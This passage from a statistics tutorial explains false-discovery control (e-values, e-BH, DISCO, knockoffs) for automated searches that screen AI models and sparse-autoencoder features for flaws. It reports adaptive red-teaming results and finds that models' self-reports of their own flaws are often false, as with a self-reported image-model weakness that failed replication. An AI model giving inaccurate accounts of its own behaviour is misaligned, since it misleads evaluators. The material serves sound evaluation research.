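Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, describe an e-value as the result of a bet against the null hypothesis, which here is that a behaviour is sound. The team starts with a capital of 1, and its final capital is the e-value. The e-value is never negative, and it averages at most 1 if the behaviour is sound, so the team cannot expect to profit in that case. By Markov's inequality, the final capital for a sound behaviour is c or more with probability at most 1/c, so a large final capital is evidence of a flaw.

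Suppose the tolerated rate of bad responses is 1% and the team bets that the real rate is 10%. Each bad response multiplies the capital by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and each good one multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.909. At a true rate of 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1,

and at lower rates it is below 1. If five of 50 responses are bad, the capital ends at about 1,370. If none are, it ends at 0.0085.

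The running capital is an e-process, which means its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever the team stops, even if the team decides when to stop by watching the capital. The team has to use the capital at the moment it stops, because the highest value reached along the way is not an e-value.

Stopping early can save a lot of sampling. Suppose each of 5,000 probes runs this bet until its capital falls below 0.1 or reaches 50,000, the level needed to flag a lone flaw. A probe for a sound behaviour that occurs in exactly 1% of responses drops out after about 33 responses on average. If a flaw occurs in 10% of responses, its probe reaches 50,000 about 90% of the time. The screen takes roughly 165,000 responses, whereas the fixed design with 50 responses per probe took 250,000 and caught such a lone flaw 38% of the time.

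E-values are also easy to combine. A team can multiply them if each new bet is fair given everything that came before, which is how an e-process works. If the team doesn't know how the bets are related, it can average the e-values instead, and the result is an e-value under any dependence. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, point out that even an e-value of 3 is worth combining with the next experiment's result, while a p-value of 0.1 is hard to reuse once someone has chosen the next experiment because of it.

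A team that already has a valid p-value p can convert it with

E = κp^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the team fixes in advance. The conversion works because the function falls as p rises and its average over a uniform p-value is exactly 1. For p = 0.0001, κ = 0.5 gives an e-value of 50 and κ = 0.1 gives 398. Both are far below 1/p, which is 10,000. Picking the best κ after seeing p would give 399, but the result would not be a valid e-value. Vovk and Wang show that averaging over all κ is valid, and this gives 118. In the other direction, 1/E is always a valid p-value.

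### The e-BH rule and its proof

Wang and Ramdas's e-BH rule sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th largest is at least m/(αk), and flags the behaviours with the k largest e-values. This is the same as running BH on 1/E. Unlike BH, e-BH controls the FDR without a correction under any dependence between the e-values.

The proof is short. If the rule flags R behaviours and each has an e-value e_i of at least m/(αR), then 1/R ≤ αe_i/m for each of them. Adding this up over the flagged true nulls gives

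FDP ≤ (α/m) × the sum of e_i over all true nulls.

Each e-value in that sum averages at most 1, so the FDR is at most αm0/m. This bound holds even when the e-values are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

The proof uses only one fact about e-BH, which is that every flagged e-value is at least m/(αR). Wang therefore notes that the guarantee covers every rule with this property, the e-value version of self-consistency. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) adds that nothing similar holds for p-values. An e-value rule that meets the condition can search from either end of the list and use critical values of any shape, without anyone having to work out whether strong or weak flaws are the worst case.

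E-values also make filtering simpler. In the last section, merging cut a list of 100 flags to 13 entries. With 5,000 probes and α = 0.1, the false discovery rate guarantee holds for the merged list if each entry rests on a behaviour with an e-value of at least 50,000/13, or about 3,850, even if someone grouped the flags after seeing them. The guarantee doesn't cover a more lenient rule, such as one that always flags e-values above 1,000.

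Two other mistakes can void the guarantee. The first is judge error, which affects e-values as it does p-values. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of good responses, the bet above has an average multiplier of 1.09 for a behaviour at the tolerated rate, and after 50 responses the expected e-value is about 74 instead of 1. The second is to run an FDR rule repeatedly while collecting more data in response to the e-values, which *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (2026) warns against. A team can safely apply e-BH once, to the capital of every probe when the search stops, but should not pool the lists from several earlier looks.

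### What the freedom costs

The table uses the earlier screen of 5,000 probes with 50 responses each, at α = 0.1. For each number of bad responses, it shows how many behaviours must have at least that many before each rule flags them. The direct bet is the bet on a 10% rate.

| Bad responses out of 50 | BH | e-BH, direct bet | e-BH, converted p-value, κ = 0.1 | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
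| 4 | 80 | 401 | 1,520 | 726 |
| 5 | 8 | 37 | 177 | 67 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 18 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Converting p-values to e-values loses power. With 80 flaws that each affect 10% of responses, e-BH usually finds about 31 using the converted p-values, the same as the Benjamini-Yekutieli rule. Using the direct bet, it usually finds about 46, as many as plain BH.

The direct bet does well here because the team guessed the flaw's rate exactly. If the team had bet on a rate of 50%, five bad responses in 50 would have left it with a capital of about 0.00001. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* reports that neither e-BH nor the Benjamini-Yekutieli rule is always more powerful than the other.

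The team can avoid part of the loss if it knows the exact distribution of its e-values under the null hypothesis. E-BH compares e-values only with m/α, m/(2α), m/(3α) and so on, so it doesn't use any evidence that falls between two of these thresholds. Wang and Ramdas's boosted version makes up for this by multiplying each e-value by a factor of at least 1.

### Which e-value rules can be improved

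Even without such knowledge, the closed e-BH rule of Xu and colleagues improves on e-BH. It uses their condition for valid lists from the last section, with e_S as the average of the e-values in each set S.

If two behaviours have e-values of 15 and 6 and α = 0.1, e-BH flags neither, because it needs one e-value of at least 20 or two of at least 10. Closed e-BH can flag both. Each behaviour is half of the flagged list, so each needs an e-value of at least 0.5/α = 5. The pair is the whole list, so its average e-value must be at least 1/α = 10, and it is 10.5. Closed e-BH never flags fewer behaviours than e-BH. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) proves a similar improvement under the name eBH+.

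Sun and Wang (2026), in *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values*, allow the averages to be weighted, with different weights for every set S. They prove that for any e-value rule that controls the FDR under arbitrary dependence, some rule of this kind matches or beats it. If the weights are all positive and α is below 1/2, no other valid rule can always flag everything that such a rule flags and sometimes more. Under these conditions, a team can therefore give more weight to behaviours that looked suspicious in an earlier screen and still have a rule that can't be improved in this way. These results don't show whether BH itself, which uses p-values, can be improved. The practical gain over e-BH may also be small, since e-BH and closed e-BH gave almost identical results in the experiments in *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis*.

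*Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) shows that every rule that controls the FDR is a case of closed e-BH. Sun and Wang cite a related result that plain e-BH can reproduce any such rule if its inputs need to meet the e-value condition only in total. If the rule flags R of the m behaviours, each flagged behaviour gets the value m/(αR) and the others get 0. Over the true nulls, these values add up to m × FDP/α, which averages at most m if the FDR is at most α. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the e-BH proof needs only this bound on the total. With these values as inputs, e-BH flags exactly what the original rule flagged. A team can combine several valid rules by averaging these values for each behaviour and running e-BH on the averages.

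### Behaviour discovery as a testing problem

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this theory to automated searches in November 2026. They define a behaviour discovery algorithm as a procedure that sends at most a fixed number of queries to a target model and returns a set of rejected null hypotheses. Each discovery is a claim about a pattern, such as "the model fails on snowflake drawings", so a single striking failure doesn't count as one.

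They tested five existing ways of finding such patterns with a language model, none of which includes a statistical test:

- Self-report asks the target model to describe its own behaviour.
- Uniform probing spreads queries evenly over fixed categories.
- Repeated-sample probing covers fewer categories but samples each query several times.
- Adaptive red teaming writes each batch of difficult queries after reading the previous responses.
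- The investigator agent keeps a research log and uses it to choose queries and write its conclusions.

To control the FDR, Madras and colleagues wrapped each method in e-BH. They reserved half of the query budget for testing the proposed hypotheses on fresh responses, turned the resulting p-values into e-values and applied boosted e-BH at α = 0.1. The table gives the estimated FDRs, averaged separately over text tasks and image tasks.

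| Method | Text, alone | Images, alone | Text, with e-BH | Images, with e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Uniform probing | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The FDRs of roughly 0.4 and above in the first section are averages over all tasks without e-BH, and they vary widely between tasks. Even on a single text task, adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 0.08 when a Claude model ran the search and 0.83 when a Gemini model did.

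The wrapper reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Some of that loss comes from the queries used for testing, since both versions had the same total budget.

### Why the number of hypotheses matters

The e-BH proof assumes that m is fixed. In an adaptive search, a false alarm can end the search early and make m small, in which case the proof fails.

For example, take a flawless model and α = 0.1. Let the j-th e-value be 10j with probability 1/(10j) and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 1. The search stops at the first nonzero e-value. If that is the j-th, then m = j, and e-BH flags the behaviour because 10j equals m/α. A search of up to 30 hypotheses flags something about a third of the time, and every flag is false, so its FDR is about 0.33.

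The safe solution is to fix an upper limit M on the number of hypotheses and use M in place of m. But if M is 30 and the search tests only ten hypotheses, every e-value has to be three times as large as it would with m = 10.

### How DISCO works

DISCO, short for Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes, lets the team use the number of hypotheses it actually tested. It does so by limiting what the search can see:

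1. A language model picks a hypothesis, either a new one or one already under test. It sees the earlier hypotheses and a coarse label for the e-value of each, such as "moderate evidence", but none of the target's responses.
2. A separate call to a model writes a batch of new queries for that hypothesis, and the target answers them.
3. A statistical test, fixed before the hypothesis's first batch, gives a p-value. DISCO converts it and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.
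4. DISCO freezes the hypothesis once its e-value reaches a ceiling or it has had a set number of batches. No one can query it again after that.
5. When the budget runs out, DISCO applies e-BH to all hypotheses tested, at an adjusted level.

The guarantee depends on the freezing rule and the coarse labels. It also assumes that the p-values of true nulls follow a known distribution and that the target's answer to a query does not depend on earlier queries. Together, these four conditions ensure that, given the labels of a sound behaviour, its exact e-value is independent of the rest of the search, including the final number of hypotheses.

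Let P_H be the chance that a sound behaviour's e-value ever reaches the ceiling, and let E_A be the expected e-value of a sound behaviour that has stayed below it, taken at the number of batches where this is highest. The team can calculate both by simulation. Before the run, the bound is

FDR ≤ αE_A + M × P_H.

The first term comes from applying the e-BH proof to runs in which no sound behaviour reaches the ceiling. The second comes from treating every behaviour listed in the other runs as a false discovery.

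With α = 0.05, M = 30, κ = 0.2, a ceiling of 50 and at most three batches per hypothesis, E_A is 0.75 and P_H is 0.0026. The bound on the FDR is then about 0.12, and a sharper calculation that takes the query budget into account lowers it to 0.068. With a ceiling of 200 and up to ten batches, the sharper bound is 0.047, so the team could run e-BH at level 0.054 and still have an FDR of at most 0.05. Finer labels raise the bound. In one setting where the search receives three labels instead of two, E_A is 5.3 and the bound is 0.28.

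The second bound depends on what happened in the run. Let ε be the sum of the expected null e-values of the hypotheses that ended below the ceiling, given how many batches each received, divided by the number of hypotheses tested. Let δ be the number tested times P_H. With probability at least 1 minus the average of δ, no sound behaviour reaches the ceiling, and among runs where none does, the FDR of e-BH at level α is at most αε. The team can therefore run e-BH at level α/ε to keep the FDR among those runs at or below α. To keep it at or below α over all runs, the team has to use the stricter level (α − δ)/ε.

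The third assumption fits a flaw screen poorly, because most sound behaviours have rates below the tolerated one, so their p-values tend to be larger than the assumed distribution implies. For that case, Madras and colleagues give a fallback bound on the FDR of α + M/ceiling, which allows an extra 0.6 when M = 30 and the ceiling is 50. A team can get a tighter bound by keeping the simulated P_H and replacing only E_A with 1. The simulated P_H is still an upper bound because larger p-values only make it harder to reach the ceiling. In the first example above, this change raises the bound from about 0.12 to about 0.13.

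### The five tasks and how replication estimated the FDR

Madras and colleagues ran DISCO on two text tasks and three image tasks, with 400 to 900 queries per search:

- Word Count looks for dishes whose recipes are longer in one of two languages, French or English.
- Hedging looks for topics on which the model answers without hedging words.
- Cats looks for prompts that change the colour of the cats a model draws.
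- Handedness looks for activities that a model shows as right-handed unusually often.
- Symmetry looks for patterns that a model completes as a mirror image unusually well or badly.

Nobody has a list of a model's true behaviours, so the experimenters tried to replicate each discovery with 100 fresh queries and counted it as true if the new p-value was at most 0.05. This test can miss small effects, so their main FDR estimate uses Storey's method with λ = 0.5, which here gives twice the share of discoveries with replication p-values above 0.5, capped at 1.

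That maximum matters for short lists. If a run's only discovery is false, the estimate is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so it averages half the true error. Replication also used the same models as the search, so a grading error that recurs in both stages would make a false pattern appear to replicate.

One verified discovery was that prompts about gentle cats produce more orange cats than prompts about angry ones. Self-report did worse on Symmetry. The reported flaw was that GPT-image-2 fails on dense or fragmented patterns and non-white backgrounds, but the model passed 99 of 100 new cases.

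The next table compares the searches that track e-values throughout with the investigator agent inside the e-BH wrapper. True discoveries are averages per run.

| Search at α = 0.1 | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, text | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive search with a fixed limit M | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
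| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Flag any e-value that passes 10 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

DISCO found over 60% more true patterns than the same kind of search with a fixed limit. It had no advantage on Symmetry, where both found about one pattern per run. DISCO's figures combine two versions. In one, the search had access to only three coarse labels. In the other, it had access to exact e-values and the responses themselves. The bound in this second version used the actual e-values below the ceiling, so a single large e-value can make it useless.

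The average δ was 0.041 on the text tasks and 0.023 on the image tasks, so DISCO's conditional guarantee held with about 97% probability.

The rule in the last row of the table controls the error of each test separately and does not control the FDR, yet its measured FDR was also about 0.01. Most hypotheses that survived to the end of these searches were probably true, so these tasks did little to test the guarantees. In a synthetic search where real patterns were sparse, the same rule's FDR exceeded the target, while DISCO and the fixed-limit search stayed below it at all four levels tested, from 0.01 to 0.2.

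The measured FDR exceeded 0.1 for several methods inside the e-BH wrapper, but only on image tasks. On Handedness it was 0.29 for self-report, 0.21 for adaptive red teaming, 0.20 for repeated-sample probing and 0.17 for the investigator agent. For the first three, the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 0.1. On Cats, the FDR was 0.17 for self-report and 0.13 for the investigator agent. Madras and colleagues suspect that these methods sometimes produced hypotheses too vague to test properly. The e-BH theorem does not protect against this, because it assumes that the search and the replication test the same claim.

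### Audits that can stop at any time

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues designed a test for teams that have only a few dozen expert labels and want to know whether a system has any serious weakness. Their null hypothesis is that the system's average score is at least a threshold q in every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of its inputs (5% in their experiments).

The auditor chooses a subgroup using all earlier results, draws a random case from it, has someone label the answer, and bets that the system is doing worse than q. Under the null hypothesis, every subgroup the auditor could choose meets the target, so no way of choosing makes the bet profitable on average. The test rejects the null when the capital reaches 1/α, and if the null is true, the chance of this ever happening is at most α.

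Suppose q is 83% and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 58%. Each wrong answer multiplies the capital by 0.42/0.17, or about 2.5, and each correct one by 0.58/0.83, or about 0.7. If the auditor has found a subgroup where the accuracy really is 58%, the capital will reach 20, the threshold for α = 0.05, after about 20 cases on average.

An auditor rarely knows the failure rate or finds the weak spot immediately. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested two other ways of betting: re-estimating the failure rate from past cases, and spreading the initial capital over many possible starting times so that early losses in the wrong subgroups do less damage.

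Concluding that a system has passed an audit requires a separate test, whose null hypothesis is that, from some point within a chosen budget of cases, the auditor will select only failing subgroups. Rejecting this hypothesis means the system has passed this particular audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no test valid at every stopping time is useful for declaring a pass before the budget is used up, because the chance of correctly declaring one is no higher than the test's permitted error rate. They also prove that a pass shows the system is sound everywhere only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor is certain to eventually find a failing subgroup if one exists.

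They first simulated a system that answers GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and made it worse at chemistry by varying amounts. Over 100 runs per setting, the adaptive test that found the weakness most often was the bet that both re-estimated the failure rate and spread its starting times. An auditor given the weakness's location in advance needed as few as 15 to 25 cases. No method reported a weakness when there was none. But auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the degraded systems, because they rarely sampled the questions where the system was weak.

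The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories and agreed with the system 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst category. With q at 83%, the same combined bet again had the highest power among the adaptive tests and needed the fewest cases. Although the auditor did not see the categories, it learned to sample the less accurate ones more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it.

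The minimum subgroup size is an important restriction for red teaming, because a jailbreak that works with one carefully built prompt affects a negligible share of inputs and so doesn't contradict the null hypothesis. The test also shows only that some weak subgroup exists, not which one. A team that needs a list of weak subgroups can fix its categories in advance, run a separate e-process for each one, and apply e-BH to the results when it stops testing.

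## Screening interpretability features

A team with access to a model's internals can also search them for the source of an unwanted behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to represent the activity of one layer of a language model as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active on any one text. Single features often match something people recognise, such as a word or a grammatical pattern. One layer can have tens of thousands of features, and the team wants to know which are associated with the behaviour.

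Each feature is now a hypothesis. The data are a table with one row per text, and each row gives the activation of every feature and a label for whether the model misbehaved. A true null is a feature that is not associated with the label.

### What "no tie" means

The simplest null hypothesis is that the feature and the label are independent. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) instead use the null hypothesis that the two are independent given all the other features.

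The choice of null hypothesis can change almost the whole list of true discoveries. Suppose a model gives harmful advice when one feature is active, and 40 other features tend to fire on the same texts. With enough data, a test of simple independence flags all 41 features, and all of them are true discoveries under that null hypothesis, but 40 are false discoveries under the second.

Testing whether each feature on its own is independent of the label can also miss relevant features. In an example by Candès and colleagues, two features are each on with probability one half, independently of each other, and the label is positive when exactly one of them is on. The two features together determine the label, even though each one alone is unrelated to it.

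### Why simple tests mislead

SAE training penalises activity, so a typical feature is exactly zero on most texts and occasionally large. This makes rare features hard to detect. Suppose half of 4,096 texts show the behaviour, and the team tests whether each of 32,768 features fires more often on those texts. At α = 0.1, the first critical value of the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) rule is about 0.000003. A feature that fires only on texts showing the behaviour must fire on at least 19 of them to be flagged on its own.

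Features also fire together, because related ideas occur in the same texts and an SAE can split one idea across several features. This makes the tests correlated, and the team has no particular reason to expect the positive dependence that the BH guarantee requires.

A regression on all the features at once does test the second null hypothesis, but the usual p-values can be far too small when there are many features relative to the number of texts. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 200 features and 500 observations. Irrelevant features had p-values of 0.001 or less between 1.5% and 2.3% of the time, instead of 0.1%. The problem was just as bad with 2,000 features and 5,000 observations. At these rates, screening 512 irrelevant features would produce about ten p-values this small, instead of about 0.5 if the p-values were valid.

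### How knockoffs work

The model-X knockoffs of Candès and colleagues do without p-values. They give each feature a synthetic copy that has no link to the label of its own, and use the copies as a control group:

1. Generate a copy of every feature without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged.
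2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the features and the copies together. A common choice is a lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero.
3. For each feature, compute W, the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its copy.
4. Find the smallest t above 0 at which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most α. Flag every feature with W ≥ t, or nothing if no t qualifies.

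For example, if 40 features have W ≥ 0.5 and 3 have W ≤ −0.5, the ratio at t = 0.5 is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1, so this t qualifies at α = 0.1.

If an irrelevant feature is correlated with a relevant one, its copy must have the same correlation, or the regression will tend to select the original over the copy. Shuffling the feature's column breaks that correlation, so it doesn't produce a valid copy. The comparison must also treat originals and copies alike. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives an example that fails this requirement: measuring how a fitted model's performance changes when a copy replaces one feature.

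If the copies are valid, nothing in the data distinguishes an irrelevant feature from its copy. The sign of its W is therefore a fair coin flip, independent of the other irrelevant features' signs. Let V₊ be the number of irrelevant features with W ≥ t, V₋ the number with W ≤ −t, and R the number flagged. Then

FDP = V₊/R = [V₊ / (1 + V₋)] × [(1 + V₋) / R].

Step 4 keeps the second factor at or below α. For a fixed t, the first factor averages at most 1 because the signs are coin flips. A martingale argument extends this to the t that the rule chooses. The FDR is therefore at most α. This holds for any number of features, any correlation between them and any relationship between features and label, provided the rows are independent and the team knows the joint distribution of the features. Treating every token of a text as a separate row would violate the independence condition.

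### How the threshold differs from BH

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) note in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that the knockoff threshold can be read as a step-up rule. Like BH, it selects as many features as possible while keeping the estimated share of false alarms at or below α. But BH calculates the expected number of false alarms from the cut-off, whereas knockoffs estimate it by counting the features whose scores are at or below the negative of the cut-off. Knockoffs therefore have no fixed critical values t_k, so the t_k/k test from the section on step-up rules doesn't apply.

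BH and knockoffs also reach their highest FDR in different situations. With independent tests, BH's FDR is highest when every null is true. With knockoffs at α = 0.1, flagging anything in that situation essentially requires the ten values of W that are largest in absolute value to all be positive, which has a probability of about 0.001. If instead 100 obvious features have the largest values of W and several hundred irrelevant ones follow, the FDR is between 0.09 and 0.1. The knockoff FDR is closest to α when many features are relevant, but it never exceeds α if the copies are valid.

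Because of the "1 +" in the ratio, any non-empty list must have at least 1/α entries. At α = 0.1 the rule flags either nothing or at least ten features, so if a behaviour depends on just three features, the rule can't flag those three alone. BH can flag a single feature if its p-value is small enough.

Candès and colleagues also describe a conditional randomisation test, which repeats the fit with many fresh copies of a feature to give that feature a valid p-value. To flag just one feature among 32,768 with BH at α = 0.1, the team would need about 330,000 fits per feature, while knockoffs need one fit for the whole screen.

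### Knockoffs applied to a language model

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, to find features tied to sentiment in 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar tested the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in the SAE. At α = 0.1, the rule flagged 129 features, all with W of at least 0.158. That threshold qualifies only if at most 11 features had W of −0.158 or below.

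To generate the copies, Enkhbayar treated the activations as multivariate normal and estimated their covariances from the same sentences. Enkhbayar writes that the paper's FDR guarantee requires no assumption of normality. That is true of knockoffs in general, but these copies are exact only if the activations are multivariate normal with those covariances.

The features are clearly not Gaussian. Of the ten with the highest W, one was active on only 5.2% of the sentences, and the most active was still inactive on 26%. An inactive feature is exactly zero, which a Gaussian copy practically never is, so the original and its copy are easy to tell apart and the swap condition fails.

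Barber and colleagues derived a bound for copies that are only approximately right:

FDR ≤ αe^ε + P(the discrepancy exceeds ε for some irrelevant feature).

The discrepancy compares a feature's true distribution, given the other features, with the assumed one, and sums the differences over all rows. To keep the bound's first term near 0.11 at α = 0.1, ε can be about 0.1, which for 4,096 sentences allows a net discrepancy of only about 0.00002 per sentence. The theorem also assumes that the true and assumed distributions can produce the same values. Gaussian copies of features with many exact zeros violate this assumption, so the bound doesn't apply and the study's finite-sample guarantee doesn't hold.

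The actual FDR could still be close to 10%, because knockoffs sometimes work even with poor copies. In *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) used Gaussian copies of categorical data on HIV mutations, and the FDR stayed near its target of 0.2 in almost all cases. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the data, Gaussian copies control the FDR in the limit of large samples when W comes from simple correlations or certain linear regressions. These proofs do not cover the lasso-type logistic regression that Enkhbayar used.

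The closest comparison to SAE features is a simulation in *Deep Knockoffs* (2018), where each observation had 100 features, of which a random 30 shared one value and the other 70 were zero. The correlation between any two features was only about 0.29, but Gaussian copies of the features failed to control the FDR. Gaussian copies also failed for heavy-tailed features, although they worked for Gaussian mixtures and simulated genetic data. Copies from a neural network that learned more than the covariances controlled the FDR in both cases where Gaussian copies failed.

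Two checks could show how serious the problem is for a particular SAE. In *When knockoffs fail*, Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to detect violations of the swap condition and found them in common settings, especially when features were strongly dependent. For SAE features, the classifier could probably detect violations just by looking for zeros. *Deep Knockoffs* describes a more direct check, which keeps the real features but replaces the labels with artificial ones generated from a few chosen features. The team then knows which discoveries are false and can measure the FDR over many repetitions. Enkhbayar reports no such check, so the 10% is an unverified target for these 129 features.

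### What the 129 features do and do not show

Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. The result wouldn't support this even with perfect copies, because an FDR guarantee doesn't limit the proportion of false discoveries in any one list.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the roughly 75% of the 512 features that the rule didn't flag carry no sentiment signal, but the values of W suggest that some of them do. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. If the copies were valid, W would be positive about as often as negative for irrelevant features, so no more than about 180 of the 332 would be irrelevant. That leaves roughly 150 relevant features, more than the rule flagged. Enkhbayar's method of generating copies also tends to miss relevant features because, as Candès and colleagues warn, it makes each copy nearly identical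 to its original when there are many features.

As further evidence, the paper reports a "signal-to-noise" ratio of 5.4, which is the average W of the flagged features divided by the average absolute W of the rest. Some separation is inevitable because the rule flags the features with the highest W. For example, flagging the top quarter of pure Gaussian noise would give a ratio of about 2.

Enkhbayar chose the 512 most active features without using the labels, so this step does not by itself inflate the FDR. It does change the null hypothesis, which is now that a feature adds no information about the label beyond the other 511. A feature may be flagged only because it correlates with one of the 32,256 left out. The selection is also risky for a safety screen, because a feature behind a rare behaviour may have a low average activation and be excluded.

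The labels describe the sentiment of the sentences, not Pythia's behaviour. A true discovery in this study is therefore a feature that carries information about sentiment, whether or not the model uses it. A team looking for the source of a flaw should label the model's own responses. Even then, a feature can predict a behaviour without influencing it, as Enkhbayar acknowledges.

### Association and intervention

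Teams often want to change a feature after finding it. They may set its activation to zero (ablation) or push the model's activity in the feature's direction (steering). In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examined whether the statistics used to find features also predict the effects of these interventions.

In one example, the model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An importance test followed by BH selected 39 features for this kind of task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

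More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Suppose two features always have the same activation and the model's output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does nothing. A test of simple independence flags both features. The conditional null of knockoffs counts both as irrelevant, even though the second affects the output, because neither adds information about the output once the other is known. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. Natural texts show how a model responds to the combinations of activations that occur in them, but an intervention can create a combination that never occurs. Two models can therefore agree on all natural texts and still respond differently to the intervention.

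Their experiments covered one layer each of GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to measure effects. For each feature they compared two predictions, one from a linear probe and one from the gradient. The probe is a regression of the model's output on the feature's activation at the last position of the prompt. The gradient gives the model's sensitivity to a small change in its activations.

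For features selected with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the steering effect predicted from the gradient was typically 3% to 5% as large as the one predicted from the probe. A separate experiment steered the features with the largest probe coefficients. For small steps, the gradient's prediction was almost exactly right, and the probe's was typically 130 to 400 times too large.

| Test | Gradient | Probe |
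|---|---|---|
| Correct direction of the effect of ablating one feature | 91–97% | 17–35% |
| Ranked first the feature with the largest steering effect | 16 of 28 comparisons | 1 of 28 |

The probe's score in the first row is low partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no change for about a third of the selected features, although the gradient predicted a change. Almost none of these features fired at the last position, which is the only one the probe reads. In the second row, the importance statistic used for the BH selection did little better than the probe, scoring three of 28.

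The gradient's steering predictions were far off for most features at five times their highest observed activation. None of the eleven tasks involved harmful behaviour, so the size of the gap in a flaw screen is unknown.

### Making the effect the hypothesis

FDR control limits false discoveries only for the null hypothesis the team tested. For knockoffs, a false discovery is a flagged feature that adds no information about the label beyond what the other tested features give. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish that the model uses a flagged feature, that ablating it would remove the behaviour, or that a researcher has described its meaning correctly.

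The team can directly test whether a feature affects a behaviour. The null hypothesis is that ablating the feature leaves the chance of a bad response to each prompt unchanged. Suppose the team takes 129 candidate features and samples one response to each of several hundred fresh prompts, with and without each ablation. Under the null, a prompt whose result changes is equally likely to change from bad to good or from good to bad, which gives a binomial p-value for each feature.

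With BH at α = 0.1, the first critical value is 0.1/129, or about 0.0008. If only one feature passes, and all its changes are from bad to good, it needs at least 11 of them. The tests may be correlated because they share prompts, and the correction for arbitrary dependence raises this number to 13. The team can use gradients to choose the candidates with little compute, as long as it tests them on different prompts. Passing does not show that a feature is the only cause of the behaviour, and a feature that matters may still fail if another can take over its role when the team removes it.

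## Testing a custom rule by calculation and simulation before using it

A team that writes its own threshold rule can easily end up with one that no theorem covers. Suppose a team with 2,000 probes wants short lists to be very reliable, will accept more false leads when a model clearly has many flaws, and never wants to flag a p-value above 0.015. It writes a step-up rule in three parts:

- t_k = 0.05k/2,000 for ranks 1 to 20
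- t_k = 0.15k/2,000 for ranks 21 to 200
- t_k = 0.015 for every later rank

The team wants an FDR of at most 0.10. Its rule meets that limit in simulations of a flawless model, where the FDR is 0.05, and of a model with 1,000 obvious flaws, where it is 0.015. But with 20 obvious flaws, the FDR is 0.149, which is above the limit.

An audit in the following order would have found the problem:

1. Write the rule as a list of critical values and a search direction. Any merging or filtering afterwards is part of the rule too.
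2. Plot the ratio t_k/k against k.
3. Apply the quick bound, which is m times the largest ratio, and check whether the rule is self-consistent at α.
4. If neither check settles the question, compute the FDR for many combinations of m0 and flaw strength.
5. Repeat the computation with correlated probes.

For a step-up rule, the two checks in step 3 come to the same thing, since both ask whether any critical value exceeds BH's.

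### Auditing the three-part rule

The ratio is 0.000025 up to rank 20, jumps to 0.000075 at rank 21 and falls again after rank 200. The theorem about strong and weak flaws applies only if the ratio moves in one direction, so it can't be used here. By the quick bound, the FDR is at most 2,000 × 0.000075 = 0.15, but the team still doesn't know whether it stays below 0.10.

For independent probes, the FDR is m0 times the average of t_R/R, where R is the number of flags after one true null's p-value is replaced with 0. The plot therefore shows that the rule is riskiest for models where R stays between 21 and 200. Twenty obvious flaws are enough to bring R to 21, because their p-values and the replaced one make 21 zeros.

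The table gives the FDR for independent probes. In the third column, 50 flaws are obvious and the rule never flags the others, perhaps because the judge doesn't recognise them.

| Flaws | All obvious | 50 obvious, the rest never flagged | All with uniform p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.050 | – | 0.050 |
| 15 | 0.070 | – | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.149 | – | 0.050 |
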